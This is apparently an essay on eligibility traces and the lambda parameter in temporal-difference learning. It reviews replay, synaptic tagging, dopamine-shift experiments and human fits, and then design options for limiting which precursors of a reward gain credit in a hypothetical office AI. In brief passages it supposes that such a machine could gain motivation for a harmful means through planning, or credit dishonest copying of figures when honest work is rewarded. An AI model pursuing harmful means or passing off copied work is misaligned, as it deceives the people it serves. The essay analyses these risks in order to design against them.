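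With alpha at 1, one reverse replay gives a whole chain its full value, but with a small alpha the order of replay matters much less. By the counting argument for the fixed chain, n reverse replays give state k exactly the value it would have after n + k − 1 forward ones. With alpha at 0.1, state 10 reaches half its final value after about 88 reverse replays instead of about 97 forward ones. Most of the benefit comes from repetition, which takes only computing time, so a learner could receive one real reward in the afternoon and do the equivalent of a hundred trials overnight. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* is consistent with this. When the reward in a simulated maze moved from the right side to the left, agents with structured replay learned faster than one that replayed single steps at random, but reverse replay had no large advantage over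 the model's default order.

Animals replay experiences too. David Foster and Matthew Wilson recorded place cells in rats running back and forth on a track for food. When a rat paused to eat after a lap, the cells fired again in reverse order. As *Correlates of reward-predictive value in learning-related hippocampal neural activity* explains, Foster and Wilson suggested that the cells nearest the food would fire while dopamine was highest and the more distant ones as it faded, creating a slope of value that the rat could follow to the food. Later work found mostly reverse replay at rewards and forward replay before movement, which suggested that reverse replay is for learning and forward replay is for planning. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* notes that this division is no longer clear-cut.

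Human replay can also follow orders that never occurred. In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019) taught participants a rule for ordering objects, then showed them new objects in a scrambled order. When participants later rested, their brain activity ran through the new objects in the order the rule implied, faster than in the original experience. This replay reversed direction after a reward. If such replay also updates values, credit could reach a precursor by a path the learner has only inferred.

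Whether replay does update values is less certain. An influential theory by Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw treats each replayed step as an update to one stored action value. According to *Exploring replay*, the theory ranks possible replays by gain and need. Gain is how much more reward the agent would get from the resulting change in its behavior, and need is how often the agent expects to be in the state being updated. Value would then spread first to the earlier steps that most affect what the agent does.

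Other evidence suggests different functions for replay. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After learning the result, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past, which looks more like protecting old memories than spreading new value. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* likewise treats replay as a form of memory retrieval, and notes that it sometimes avoids recent routes and sometimes favors striking experiences. Engineers don't need to settle this dispute, because replay in a machine spreads value whenever the programmer uses it to update values.

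### Planning with means that have no stored value

Even perfect control over a learner's stored values would leave another source of motivation. If the learner can predict the results of its actions, it can find an action attractive because it values the result. Byrnes gives the example of a jelly bean that he would like to eat, except that a monster will bite his arm off tomorrow if he does. He doesn't need to have been bitten before to find the whole plan unattractive, because he thinks ahead to tomorrow.

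Suppose the office machine uses the feature rule, with a weight of 0 for "checking the figures" and 1 for "person satisfied". The thought of checking the figures has no value by itself. The thought of checking them to satisfy the person activates both features, so its value is 0 + 1 = 1 and the machine checks the figures.

If the machine imagines the result this vividly, checking may never gain any value of its own, because the reward is no larger than predicted and there is no error to change the weight. If "person satisfied" is only half active while the machine works, the thought has a value of 0.5, and the error is 0.5 when the person is actually satisfied. With alpha at 0.1, checking gains 0.05. Whatever the machine was thinking about just before it had the idea also gains value, because the idea raised its prediction of future reward.

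Good evidence suggests that people and animals choose this way at least sometimes. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment by Dylan Simon and Nathaniel Daw in which people found their way through rooms connected by one-way doors. At every step each door had a small chance of changing direction, so a route that had worked before might no longer exist. A model that planned through the current layout fitted people's choices better than one that relied on stored values. Activity in some brain regions that researchers usually associate with stored values also tracked the values computed by planning, so it doesn't prove that a value is stored.

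In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, participants learned which first choice led to which second stage, and separately learned that the rewards at the second stage had changed. To revise their first choice correctly, they had to combine these memories. Activity related to the first stage reappeared while participants were away from the task. This type of brain scan is too slow to show whether it reappeared as a sequence, but the result makes planning and replay harder to distinguish, since a plan made at rest may leave behind a new stored value.

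*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* concludes that rewards changed the choices of experienced mice because of what they revealed about the current state of the world, not because of the dopamine prediction errors they produced. A mouse that learns which option is currently good can change its behavior immediately, without first updating the value of every step toward that option.

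Planned motivation for a means disappears as soon as the machine learns that the means no longer works, which is what the designer wanted for useful means. But a planner can be just as motivated to use a harmful means that no reward has ever followed, and lambda has no effect on this.

### What a low lambda still prevents

The best remaining argument for a lambda of 0 is that it gives no credit to the siren that sounds once, five steps before the first reward.

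Replay can reverse this result. Suppose the machine stores that first success and replays it with one-step updates and an alpha of 0.1, and that each step has its own feature. Every replay repeats the same coincidence, with the siren and the fifth step's own feature active together, so the two gain equal weight. The siren's weight is 0.03 after 20 replays and 0.49 after 100. A machine that replays striking experiences more often would be especially likely to replay its first success many times. Replaying many different successes helps, because the step's own feature then gains weight without the siren and leaves less for the siren to gain.

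The case for a low lambda is weaker for lasting features such as the lamp, because a replacing trace removes their extra credit without changing lambda. Even with one-step updates, the lamp ends up with most of the value if the machine never experiences it apart from satisfaction.

The one clear advantage of a lambda of 0 over a longer replacing trace is therefore that it keeps early credit from reaching brief events that end before the last step. This holds only if the machine doesn't later replay the experience containing those events.

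## What trace lengths brains appear to use

A designer of a brain-like learner could choose lambda by copying the brain. This would probably rule out a lambda of 0, because synapses in several brain regions keep a trace of their recent activity. But there is no single value to copy, because the traces neuroscientists have measured last from about a second to several hours, depending on the region and on what the animal has to learn.

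### Tags at synapses

Brains store much of what they learn in the strengths of synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. According to the long-standing theory of Hebbian learning, a synapse changes when the two neurons it connects are active together. This rule alone can't assign credit for a reward, because neurons fire for milliseconds and the reward for an action often arrives seconds later.

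The leading solution is the three-factor rule, which Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review. The first two factors are the activity of the sending neuron and the state of the receiving neuron. When both are active, they leave a tag at the synapse. The tag then fades, and the synapse keeps its old strength unless a third factor arrives in time. This is usually a chemical such as dopamine, which reaches many neurons at once. In symbols,

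change in e per second = joint activity − e/τ

change in w per second = e × M

where e is the tag, τ is its time constant, w is the strength of the synapse and M is the third factor.

These equations closely resemble the TD(λ) update. The tag corresponds to the trace z, the third factor to the prediction error δ, and the synaptic strength to the weight w. A negative third factor weakens the tagged synapses. A tag forms only when both neurons are active, which makes it especially well suited to an actor. In the water errand, a synapse from "full glass" to "hand it over" would get a tag only if the robot saw the glass and handed it over.

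Few measurements of these tags existed before 2015, but theorists expected them to last between 0.2 and 2 seconds, about as long as a simple action. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who reaches for a bottle and gets it on the third try. If the tries are one second apart and the time constant is 1 second, the second try gets 37% as much credit as the third, and the first gets 14%. If the time constant is 10 seconds, the second try gets 90% and the first gets 82%, so the baby learns the failed tries almost as well as the successful one. If it is much less than a second, the tag may disappear before the milk arrives.

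Sho Yagishita and colleagues have since measured tags in brain slices from the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives a dense supply of dopamine. Ten times in one second, they released a signaling chemical onto a single synapse and made the receiving neuron fire immediately afterward. They also triggered a 0.3-second burst of dopamine, changing its timing between versions of the experiment. After 15 rounds, the synapses had grown if the dopamine began during this pairing or up to one second after it ended, but not if it began one second before the pairing or four seconds after it.

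Other regions and chemicals gave different results, which the table summarizes.

| Region and effect | Third factor | Latest delay that worked | A longer delay that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens, strengthening | Dopamine | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Visual and frontal cortex, strengthening | Norepinephrine | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Visual and frontal cortex, weakening | Serotonin | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
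| Hippocampus, strengthening | Dopamine | 1 minute | 30 minutes |

A synapse normally weakens when the receiving neuron fires just before the sending one. In an experiment on the hippocampus, dopamine turned this weakening into strengthening, even when it arrived a minute after the neurons fired.

Copying the cortical results in a machine could cause a problem. In the cortex, strengthening reached back at least 5 seconds, and weakening less than 5. If a machine's positive errors reached further back than its negative ones, a siren four seconds before a reward could gain value when the reward arrived and keep it however often the reward later failed to arrive. The cortex may avoid this problem because its two tags come from opposite orders of firing and may do different jobs. TD(λ), by contrast, uses the same trace for positive and negative errors.

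A much longer-lasting tag at the synapse affects whether a change in its strength lasts. After some kinds of stimulation, a synapse grows stronger within minutes but returns to its old strength over about an hour. If dopamine or a similar signal arrives within that hour, the synapse can make the proteins it needs to stay strong. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* distinguishes this kind of tagging from the traces in learning algorithms, but notes that other researchers have proposed that the two correspond. An event half an hour after a lesson could help preserve what the animal learned, even if that event was not the reward the lesson predicted.

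### The one-second window in behavior

Because a synapse in a slice might behave differently in a living animal, Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues (2022) looked for the same one-second window in live mice in *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*. They held each mouse's head still, played a half-second tone and delivered a drop of sugar water directly to its mouth. Each session had 180 pairings of tone and water, plus 20 trials with only the tone to test whether the mouse licked in anticipation.

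The mice learned when the water came at the start of the tone, half a second later or one second later. They did not learn when it came two seconds later, or when it came before the tone. At the half-second delay, they began to anticipate the water after about 40 pairings.

Two further tests connected this window to the nucleus accumbens. In the first, blocking CaMKII, an enzyme that may form part of the tag, prevented learning when done in the accumbens but not in the prefrontal cortex. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor in the accumbens also prevented learning, though it made the mice lick less for the water itself. In the second test, Yamaguchi and colleagues stimulated the fibers that carry signals into the accumbens instead of playing the tone. The window was the same, so the delay did not come from the time the brain takes to process a sound.

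Some of the trace may have remained at two seconds despite the failure at that delay. With a time constant of 1 second, the tone would still get 37% as much credit after a two-second delay as after a one-second delay. Only seven mice had the two-second delay, and each had a single session of about an hour, so the experiment could have missed slow learning.

Animals learn over longer delays in other tasks. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite 1 to 3 seconds for licking or pressing a lever and 10 to 60 seconds for approaching a place. They suggest that traces can build up over a sequence of events, that cortical traces last longer, and that some neurons stay active throughout the delay, which is the persistent thought from the previous section. So a rat with a one-second trace in the accumbens can still learn about something that happened a minute ago.

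One result fits the argument about lasting features less well. When the tone itself lasted until the water arrived, only the half-second tone produced a statistically significant increase in licking. Licking also rose with tones of up to 3 seconds, so a larger experiment might have found a significant effect for those too. Alternatively, many neurons may respond mainly to the start of a sound. The mouse's internal description, which is what receives credit, may then represent a continuous tone as a brief event.

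### Taste and illness

A rat that falls ill hours after drinking a new flavor will avoid that flavor, often after one experience. Psychologists call this conditioned taste aversion. A new flavor leaves a molecular trace in the insular cortex, which processes taste. Experiments on rats suggest that a strong trace, which depends on CaMKII, lasts about three hours and a weaker one lasts up to about eight.

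If a learner updated every 0.3 seconds, three hours would be 36,000 steps. A single lambda high enough to carry credit back that far would give credit to almost everything the rat did that afternoon. But in an experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling, rats drank flavored water while lights flashed and a device clicked. Rats that were then made ill learned to avoid the flavor but not the lights and clicks. Rats given electric shocks learned to avoid the lights and clicks but not the flavor.

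The brain seems to keep a long trace for events that can cause illness, such as eating, but not for lights and sounds. A designer who copied only the trace's length would build a machine that also assigned credit for the illness to lights and sounds. Evolution could make the trace selective because food is reliably more likely than a noise to cause nausea. A designer would find it harder to specify in advance what kind of event makes a person satisfied with a budget.

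### Whether dopamine responses move backward

Recordings of dopamine during learning offer another way to estimate lambda. With one-step updates in a chain of separate states, the prediction error should move back from the reward to the first cue over many trials. With a long trace, a response should instead appear at the cue from the earliest trials and grow there as the response to the reward shrinks.

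The moving error is harder to see than this suggests. In the fixed chain from the section on repeated trials, the value of the state k steps back after n trials is the probability of at least k successes in n tries. On the next trial, the error on leaving that state is the difference between two neighboring values, so it equals

the probability of exactly k − 1 successes in n tries

The errors on any one trial therefore form a bump that widens and flattens as it moves toward the cue over successive trials. The first reward produces an error of 1. With alpha at 0.1, the largest error is 0.29 after 20 trials, 0.18 after 50 and 0.13 after 100, if the bump has not yet reached the cue. To see a moving response, a researcher would have to detect a signal a fraction of the size of the first error, spread over several steps.

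In 2005, Pan and colleagues at the University of Otago recorded neurons in rats as the rats learned that tones came before a drop of sweetened water. They confirmed that 24 of the neurons, in 11 rats, were dopamine neurons. Most of those they recorded during learning began to respond to the tones within a few trials. The new responses came about 74 milliseconds after the start of a tone, and this delay did not drift. The neurons also kept responding to the water, and their response to predicted water disappeared only after many sessions.

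Pan and colleagues tried to reproduce this with a TD model. With lambda at 0 and alpha at 0.05, the error drifted backward, and the response to the reward disappeared before the response to the tone developed. With lambda at 0.9 and alpha at 0.005, the model matched the rats' responses. The long trace explains why the response to the tone appeared immediately at the right time, and the low learning rate helps explain why the response to the reward lasted.

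For years, most researchers considered the backward shift a failed prediction of the simpler models. *Timing and expectation of reward* notes that TD predicts the shift unless the traces are very long, but that experiments had not found it. It adds that dopamine responses should in theory pass back through any number of cues, each predicting the next, but that researchers had seen them pass back only as far as a second cue.

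In Pan's rats, the response to the cue appeared before the response to the reward fell, but mice showed the opposite order. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, measured activity in the dopamine fibers of the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. An odor lasted one second, and water followed a second later. In ten untrained mice, the response to the predicted water fell during the first week, but a response to the odor appeared only after two weeks.

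A one-step learner could produce the mouse result, because the error would be spread thinly between the water and the odor during those days. Menegas and colleagues didn't see it there. They also found that practiced mice learned a new odor within a single session. The mice licked differently for rewarded and unrewarded odors within 10 trials, but their dopamine responses to the two odors were still similar after 15, so some other part of the brain must have learned the difference first.

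*A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022) reported that the dopamine response moves gradually earlier during learning, both in the activity of mouse dopamine neurons and in dopamine release. An earlier version, *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2020), describes seven untrained mice that smelled an odor for one second, waited two seconds and then received water. The peak of the dopamine signal before the water moved earlier in all seven, by an average of about 4 milliseconds per trial. The shift was faster in practiced mice when an odor that had predicted either nothing or a puff of air began to predict water. Licking did not shift in the same way, so movement can't explain the result.

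Their choice of sensor may explain why others had missed the shift. A fluorescent sensor responds slowly and combines signals from many neurons, so it adds up the small errors in the bump. In simulations, this summing made the shift easier to see in a TD(λ) learner but did not create a shift in a Monte Carlo learner. The longer delay between odor and water also helped reveal the shift.

The result fits many values of lambda, though it is often taken as support for one-step learning. Value in a fixed chain moves back α/(1 − λ) steps per trial. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, a shift of 4 milliseconds per trial is 0.04 steps. A learner with lambda at 0 and alpha at 0.04 would match that speed, and so would one with lambda at 0.9 and alpha at 0.004. The second pair is close to the settings that Pan and colleagues chose to explain why they saw no shift. Amo and colleagues used TD(λ) in their simulations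 and suggest that more training might raise lambda, or teach the animal to treat the whole delay as one state. Their finding is evidence against a lambda of 1 with no bootstrapping, but does little to show where below 1 lambda lies.

Byrnes argues that a stepwise shift is rare in animals because they usually learn in far fewer repetitions than it would require. At 4 milliseconds per trial, a response would need about 750 trials to cross the three seconds in this experiment. His account also suggests that a shift is more likely when no cue or thought lasts until the reward. The odor ended two seconds before the water, so nothing in the mouse's surroundings lasted that long. A person who goes upstairs for a sweater, by contrast, has the sweater in mind throughout. The mouse results are therefore compatible with his view, although nobody has shown that such lasting thoughts are what makes human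 learning fast.

### Replacing the reward with dopamine

A natural reward affects the whole brain, which makes it hard to tell where a response to a cue comes from. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward with light that stimulated dopamine fibers in one part of the nucleus accumbens. Stimulation followed one odor on 75% of trials, and nothing followed another odor.

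In five mice, dopamine gradually began to respond to the first odor. It also dipped when the expected stimulation didn't come, and the response to expected stimulation shrank. Three control mice showed none of these changes. The new responses were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues think this could be because they stimulated a small area on one side of the brain, or because something that normally accompanies a reward was missing.

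The researchers then looked for the source of the prediction error. Neurons in the accumbens with the D1 dopamine receptor came to respond to the rewarded odor throughout the trial, as a stored value should. In mice with no training, stimulating these neurons made dopamine rise when the stimulation began and dip when it ended. Dopamine thus responded mainly to changes in the input, as a temporal difference requires. During sustained stimulation, dopamine also fell slightly below its usual level, as TD predicts if gamma is below 1. Campbell and colleagues used these responses to estimate gamma at about 0.53 per second. An earlier estimate from mice was 0.56, but another was about 0.9.

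At a discount factor of 0.53 per second, a reward ten seconds away would have less than 0.2% of its full value, so either the brain has other circuits with longer horizons or much of an animal's patience comes from outside this circuit. The experiment shows that the brain has the parts for bootstrapping, though it doesn't measure lambda. It also shows that a learner copied from this circuit and given a short trace could still spread values backward.

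In settings more complex than a box with one odor and one reward, the two ways of spreading value seem to work together. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) describes rats looking for rewards in a changing maze. As a rat ran toward a reward port, its dopamine rose in proportion to the value of each place. After an outcome, some of these values changed progressively along the rat's path, as in TD learning. Others changed throughout the maze, including off that path, which the study attributes to an internal model. Such a model lets a rat revalue a place without an eligibility trace from a recent visit.

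### Lambda fitted to human behavior

Researchers can't measure synaptic tags in healthy people, so they fit lambda to behavior. They build learners with different values of lambda and find which value best predicts what people do next.

*Short-term memory traces for action bias in human reinforcement learning* (2007) used a game in which the choice with the largest immediate reward was not the best long-run strategy. The length of the pause between choices had a seemingly counterintuitive effect on how well people played, which a TD model could explain if its traces lasted over several choices. The pause effect matters for anyone trying to reproduce the result, because a trace that fades with each choice would be the same after a long pause as after a short one. Gerstner and colleagues cite a simpler finding, that people learn less well when a reward comes 10 seconds after an action and they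 keep acting in the meantime.

The most precise estimates come from an experiment with no rewards. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) studied how people learn which states tend to follow which. A successor representation is a table that stores, for each state, how often every other state is likely to follow, with later visits counting for less. A learner can calculate a state's value by multiplying each of these numbers by the reward at the corresponding state and adding the results. It can also learn the table by TD, using errors in predicting states instead of errors in predicting reward.

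Each person responded to 1,500 stimuli as fast as possible by pressing one or two keys. The order came from a random walk on a hidden network, so some stimuli were likely to follow others. People respond faster to what they expect, so researchers can infer their predictions from their reaction times. Each of the three groups had a different kind of network.

| Network | People | Fitted lambda | 95% interval | 1 / (1 − λ) |
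|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 173 | 0.752 | 0.682 to 0.812 | 4.0 |
| Regular lattice | 185 | 0.637 | 0.448 to 0.798 | 2.8 |
| Random | 177 | 0.786 | 0.725 to 0.838 | 4.7 |

The last column is the average number of steps in the lambda-return, ignoring the discount. On this measure, people's predictions reached back three to five stimuli at a time. All three intervals exclude 0 and 1. The fit also became significantly worse when Kahn and colleagues fixed lambda at 1.

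Because a fitted value depends on the rest of the model, the researchers also looked for direct signs of a trace. Suppose a person sees S, X, T and then S again. A learner with a trace, unlike a one-step learner, has already connected S with T despite the X between them, so it expects T next. People responded to the next T about 30 milliseconds faster than after a matched sequence that didn't begin with S.

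A second test looked for bootstrapping. In the sequence B, T, S, B, S, the learner first finds that T follows B. When B then follows S, a one-step learner passes B's prediction back to S and should expect T the next time S appears. People showed no significant sign of this. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people learn mostly through traces in this task, but they don't rule out bootstrapping.

The model that best predicted reaction times on its own had no connections between stimuli and predicted only that recent stimuli would appear again. Adding the successor representation to this model improved the predictions, but the successor representation explained less of the behavior than the simpler model did, and the estimates of lambda describe only that smaller part.

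### Why a fitted lambda is not a time constant

Copying people's lambda of 0.75 into a machine would be a mistake, because that value is per stimulus and a machine's steps may be much shorter or longer. For a given trace, lambda also depends on gamma. If the trace has a time constant of 1 second, as in the accumbens, and gamma is 0.53 per second, as Campbell and colleagues estimated, then lambda is 0.69 with one-second steps, 0.90 with 0.3-second steps and 0.96 with 0.1-second steps. If gamma were 0.9 per second instead, lambda with one-second steps would be 0.41.

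In Pan's model, the same lambda can correspond to different lengths of time. The model divides the time from the first of two tones to the water into 15 steps. In the experiment, the tones lasted either half a second or two seconds, and the gap between them was as long as a tone, so a step stands for 0.1 seconds with the short tones and 0.4 seconds with the long ones. A lambda of 0.9 gives a time constant of 0.95 seconds with the short tones, which is close to the measured tag in the accumbens, but 3.8 seconds with the long ones.

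A fitted lambda also includes the effect of any other process that connects events across a gap. If someone keeps a stimulus in mind, replays the last few stimuli, or represents three of them as one group, a model without these abilities will need a higher lambda to match the person's behavior. Kahn and colleagues mention backward replay as one way the brain might do this kind of learning. Fast sweeps through recent events, like George's theta sequences, could also make a short tag cover more of them. If a designer copied the fitted lambda into a machine that already had working memory and replay, the effects of these processes would be counted twice, and credit would reach further back than it does in people.

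The same caution applies to the results from Pan's rats. Pan's model treated each moment after a tone as a separate state, and the absence of a shift requires a long trace only under that assumption. A learner with a feature that lasts from the tone to the water could show an immediate response to the tone with lambda at 0.

### Accounts that reject standard TD

Some neuroscientists doubt that dopamine signals a TD error. If they are right, dopamine recordings can't be used to estimate lambda the way Pan and Amo did.

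One alternative is retrospective causal learning. A TD learner estimates how much reward will follow a cue, whereas a retrospective learner waits for a reward and then compares how often the cue came before rewards with how often it occurs in general. In the budget example, the desk lamp is on before every reward but also the rest of the time, so it gets no credit. Showing someone a result comes before nearly every reward and is otherwise rare, so it gets a lot. The method assigns credit as a designer would want in both cases, but it handles coincidences less well. A siren that sounded once, just before the first reward, would look like a strong cause until more rewards came without it.

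*Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* (Cone, Clopath and Shouval, 2024) cites recordings in which dopamine release partly followed this retrospective probability, and in which no backward shift appeared. In reply, defenders of TD ran a new test in which they gave mice extra rewards between trials, making a cue less informative about when reward would come. The mice licked less for the cue and their dopamine response to it fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but neither changed when another cue announced them. The retrospective model did not predict this difference.

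A TD model produced a smaller error at the cue when some rewards came unannounced, as long as it represented the time between trials suitably. Unannounced rewards can give value to the waiting period, which makes the cue less of an improvement. If the cue has a value of 1 and the value of the wait before it rises from 0 to 0.3, the error at the cue falls from 1 to 0.7, ignoring the discount. Recurrent networks trained by TD developed a similar representation without being given one. For the designer, this is also an example of background context gaining value in a real animal.

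Cone and colleagues object that most TD models of the brain assume every cue sets off its own chain of neurons, each marking a certain time since the cue. An animal doesn't know in advance which cues will matter or how long it will have to wait, so it would need a long, reliable chain for every sight and sound before learning anything about them. A single network shared by all cues doesn't solve the problem if its connections are fixed. In their simulation, the activity of such a network after cue C depended on whether A or B had come before, so no pattern consistently marked one second after C.

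They also point out that TD learning limits the sum of a trial's TD errors. With gamma at 1, this sum equals the reward minus the value of the moment before the cue, because each value between the cue and the reward is added once and subtracted once. If nothing predicts the cue, the sum stays at 1, the size of the reward, throughout learning. With a lower gamma, it falls during learning. This holds at any lambda. But when Cone and colleagues reanalyzed data from several experiments, the total dopamine response sometimes rose temporarily above its level at the start of training.

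This is a better test of TD than the backward shift because it doesn't depend on lambda, but interpreting it requires knowing how firing relates to error. A dopamine neuron's firing rate is about five spikes per second at rest. The rate can rise to about 100 but can't fall below zero, so adding up the neuron's activity undercounts negative errors. In one of the reanalyzed experiments, the 96 recordings also came from different neurons at different stages of training. Another objection is that many dopamine neurons continue to respond to a fully predicted reward. Amo and colleagues suggest this may be because the animal remains unsure exactly when the reward will come.

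Cone and colleagues call their alternative FLEX. In their simulation, some neurons learn to stay active from a cue until the expected reward, and others learn to fire when the reward is due. The network develops these patterns only for cues that come before rewards. The response to the cue grows first, and the response to the reward shrinks only after the network has learned the delay, as Pan and colleagues saw early in training. No response travels backward from the reward to the cue, so FLEX has more difficulty explaining the shift that Amo and colleagues reported.

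The small recurrent networks with random feedback described in the previous section keep the TD error but avoid the calculations that Cone and colleagues consider biologically implausible, which answers part of the objection. Nobody has shown that the method would work for the thousands of cues an animal encounters.

FLEX and TD differ less in how they limit backward credit than the dispute suggests. FLEX uses eligibility traces, one for strengthening synapses and one for weakening them. In the simulated task, the reward comes one second after the cue, and the dopamine released at the reward strengthens the cue's synapses only because their traces have lasted that long. A shorter trace would at first keep credit from reaching the cue. But as in TD, a cue that has gained a dopamine response can then pass credit to whatever came just before it.

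## More selective ways to limit which precursors get credit

Lambda assigns credit by recency, so a siren and careful checking get the same credit if both occur five steps before a reward. A rat's brain is more selective about what it links to illness, because it keeps a long trace for flavors but not for lights. Engineers can also make credit depend on something other than recency. Some of their methods limit how far credit eventually spreads over many updates, as well as how far it reaches in one.

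### Changing lambda from state to state

Lambda doesn't have to be one number for the whole task. Sutton and Barto's textbook also covers learners that use a different lambda in each state:

z ← γλ(s)z + ∇V(s)

Here λ(s) belongs to the state the learner has just entered. If it is 0, the old trace disappears, and later errors can't directly change any earlier state. A designer can use this to tie the limit to an event instead of a number of steps. The office machine could keep lambda at 0.9 during an errand and drop it to 0 whenever a new request arrives. Direct credit for a smile over the budget would then reach back as far as the request, but not to the letter the machine translated before that.

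This boundary delays credit to earlier states but doesn't block it. Consider a ten-step chain with alpha at 0.1, gamma at 1 and lambda at 1, where the learner erases its trace on entering the state five steps before the reward. On the first trial, the last five states each gain 0.1 and the earlier five gain nothing. On the second trial, entering the boundary state produces an error of 0.1, the value that state gained on the first trial. The learner has not yet erased the traces of the earlier five states, so they all gain from this error at once. The table shows the value of the state ten steps before the reward.

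| Trials | Lambda 1, no boundary | Lambda 1, trace erased halfway | Lambda 0 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.000007 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The boundary delays the backward spread of value about as much as one extra step would, however many states come before it. In the office, the arrival of a request would soon gain value of its own, and then so would whatever tends to come before requests, such as waiting beside people's desks.

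The designer must also write code that recognizes the boundary. That code can't use a learned concept such as "new request", so it would need an outside cue, such as a message on a particular channel.

### Cutting the trace after an exploratory action

Christopher Watkins, who introduced Q-learning in 1989, also proposed Q(λ), a version that erases the trace of everything before an exploratory action. Q-learning stores a value for each action in each state. This value estimates how much reward would follow if the learner always took the highest-valued action from then on. To explore, the learner sometimes takes a different action. Rewards that come after such an action are poor evidence about earlier choices, because a learner that always took the highest-valued action wouldn't have gone that way. Some of the streaming learners described earlier also erase their traces after exploratory actions.

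Suppose the machine has checked a budget and then, as an experiment, tells a joke before showing it. If the person smiles, telling the joke and showing the budget get credit, but checking it gets none directly. If 10% of actions are exploratory, a trace has a 35% chance of surviving ten actions. Since most learners explore more early in training, the rule gives some protection against crediting a siren that sounded well before the first reward.

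A siren never triggers a cut, though, because it isn't an action. If it sounds after the joke, it gets credit in the usual way. The rule also concentrates credit on the joke, which the machine has tested least. In Byrnes's model, it's unclear what would count as exploratory, since a new idea can win because it already seems promising.

### Choosing which states can learn

Another option is to leave lambda alone and vary how strongly each state enters the trace:

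z ← γλz + ω(s)∇V(s)

The weight ω(s) ranges from 0 to 1. If the learner keeps a table of values, it never updates the value of a state with a weight of 0.

Suppose all values start at 0 and the designer gives "showing the result" a weight of 0, so its value stays at 0. With one-step updates, checking the figures always leads to a state with a value of 0, so neither checking nor anything before it ever gains value. This holds only with one-step updates, because a trace can carry credit past the frozen state. With lambda at 0.9, gamma at 0.99 and alpha at 0.1, a first reward of 1 right after showing would raise the value of checking by 0.089.

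This limit would make the machine less skilled. As in the earlier example where the designer held the value of every step before the reaction at 0, the actor learns nothing about how to do the work. When the machine shows a result and the person looks satisfied, the error is positive every time, because the value of showing the result can't rise to cancel it. The actor therefore keeps strengthening whatever it did at that step long after it has learned to do it.

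Features that stay active over several steps also get around the problem of the frozen state. If an intention to help is active both during checking and at the reward, the weight it gains at the reward also raises the value of checking.

### Crediting precursors that did not occur this time

An ordinary trace records the path the agent took. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (van Hasselt, Madjiheurem et al., 2020) replaces it with an estimate of the average trace over all the paths that lead to the current state. In the paper's example, an agent picks up a key, opens a door and finds an unexpected reward. A one-step update changes only the value of the state in which the door opened. An ordinary trace also credits picking up the key. An expected trace can also credit a spare key that the agent has used to reach the same door before.

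They demonstrated this in a grid where an agent moved randomly down and right until the episode ended, with a 20% chance of a reward at the end. The first reward came in the seventh episode. TD(0) then updated the value of one state, and TD(λ), with lambda at 0.9, updated the values of the states on that episode's path. The expected trace also updated the values of states on paths from earlier, unrewarded episodes.

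Averaging traces can reduce the credit that coincidental events get. Suppose the machine has often reached the last step of an errand without a reward, and then gets its first reward on a day when a siren sounds five steps earlier. With gamma at 0.99, lambda at 0.9 and alpha at 0.1, an ordinary trace gives the siren 0.063 of value. An expected trace gives it only 0.0063 if the machine moves its average trace a tenth of the way toward the current trace each time. Later rewards add a little more to the siren's value, even on days when no siren sounds. The desk lamp's credit isn't reduced, because the lamp is on during every errand and its average trace equals its actual one.

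Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that an exact expected trace makes the same change on average as an ordinary trace, with equal or lower variance. The proof assumes that the description of each state includes everything relevant to what happens next. Suppose, for example, that the machine once produced a budget by copying last year's figures, and the person noticed and was annoyed. If the machine describes that budget the same way as an honest one, a later reward for honest work will also credit copying.

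A second parameter, eta, mixes the two kinds of trace. When eta is 1, the learner uses only the trace from the path it took, and when eta is 0, it uses only the average trace. Later bootstrapping is still possible at either setting.

### Skipping an update when a thought is interrupted

Byrnes added a different control to his model in 2026. In his example, he is doing math homework and wonders whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation. A phone alarm reminds him of an appointment 0.2 seconds later. Whether he likes or dislikes the thought of the appointment, it provides no evidence about square roots. An ordinary TD update would still compare the two thoughts and change the value of the first. Byrnes thinks the brain instead briefly sets the learning rate to zero, and he calls the result "TD learning with sporadic power outages".

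Suppose checking a budget has a value of 0.8, and a ringing phone interrupts it with a thought worth 0.1. Without discounting, the error is −0.7, so with an alpha of 0.1 the value of checking falls by 0.07. Ten such interruptions would reduce it to about 0.34, even though nothing went wrong with checking. Byrnes argues that people must have some protection against this, because they can leave a partly finished plan to do something else and return to it later.

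He hypothesizes that the mechanism involves brief pauses in the firing of cholinergic interneurons, cells in the striatum that release acetylcholine. He suggests that an orienting reflex, the automatic turning of attention toward something new, can trigger these pauses.

Skipping updates can limit how far credit eventually spreads, which erasing a trace can't do. If the learner skips the update every time it enters a certain state, that state's value never passes to the state before it. The learner must also erase its trace at that point, or later errors will still update the earlier states. With lambda at 1 in the ten-step chain above, skipping the update halfway without erasing the trace would change nothing, because the error at the reward would still reach every state.

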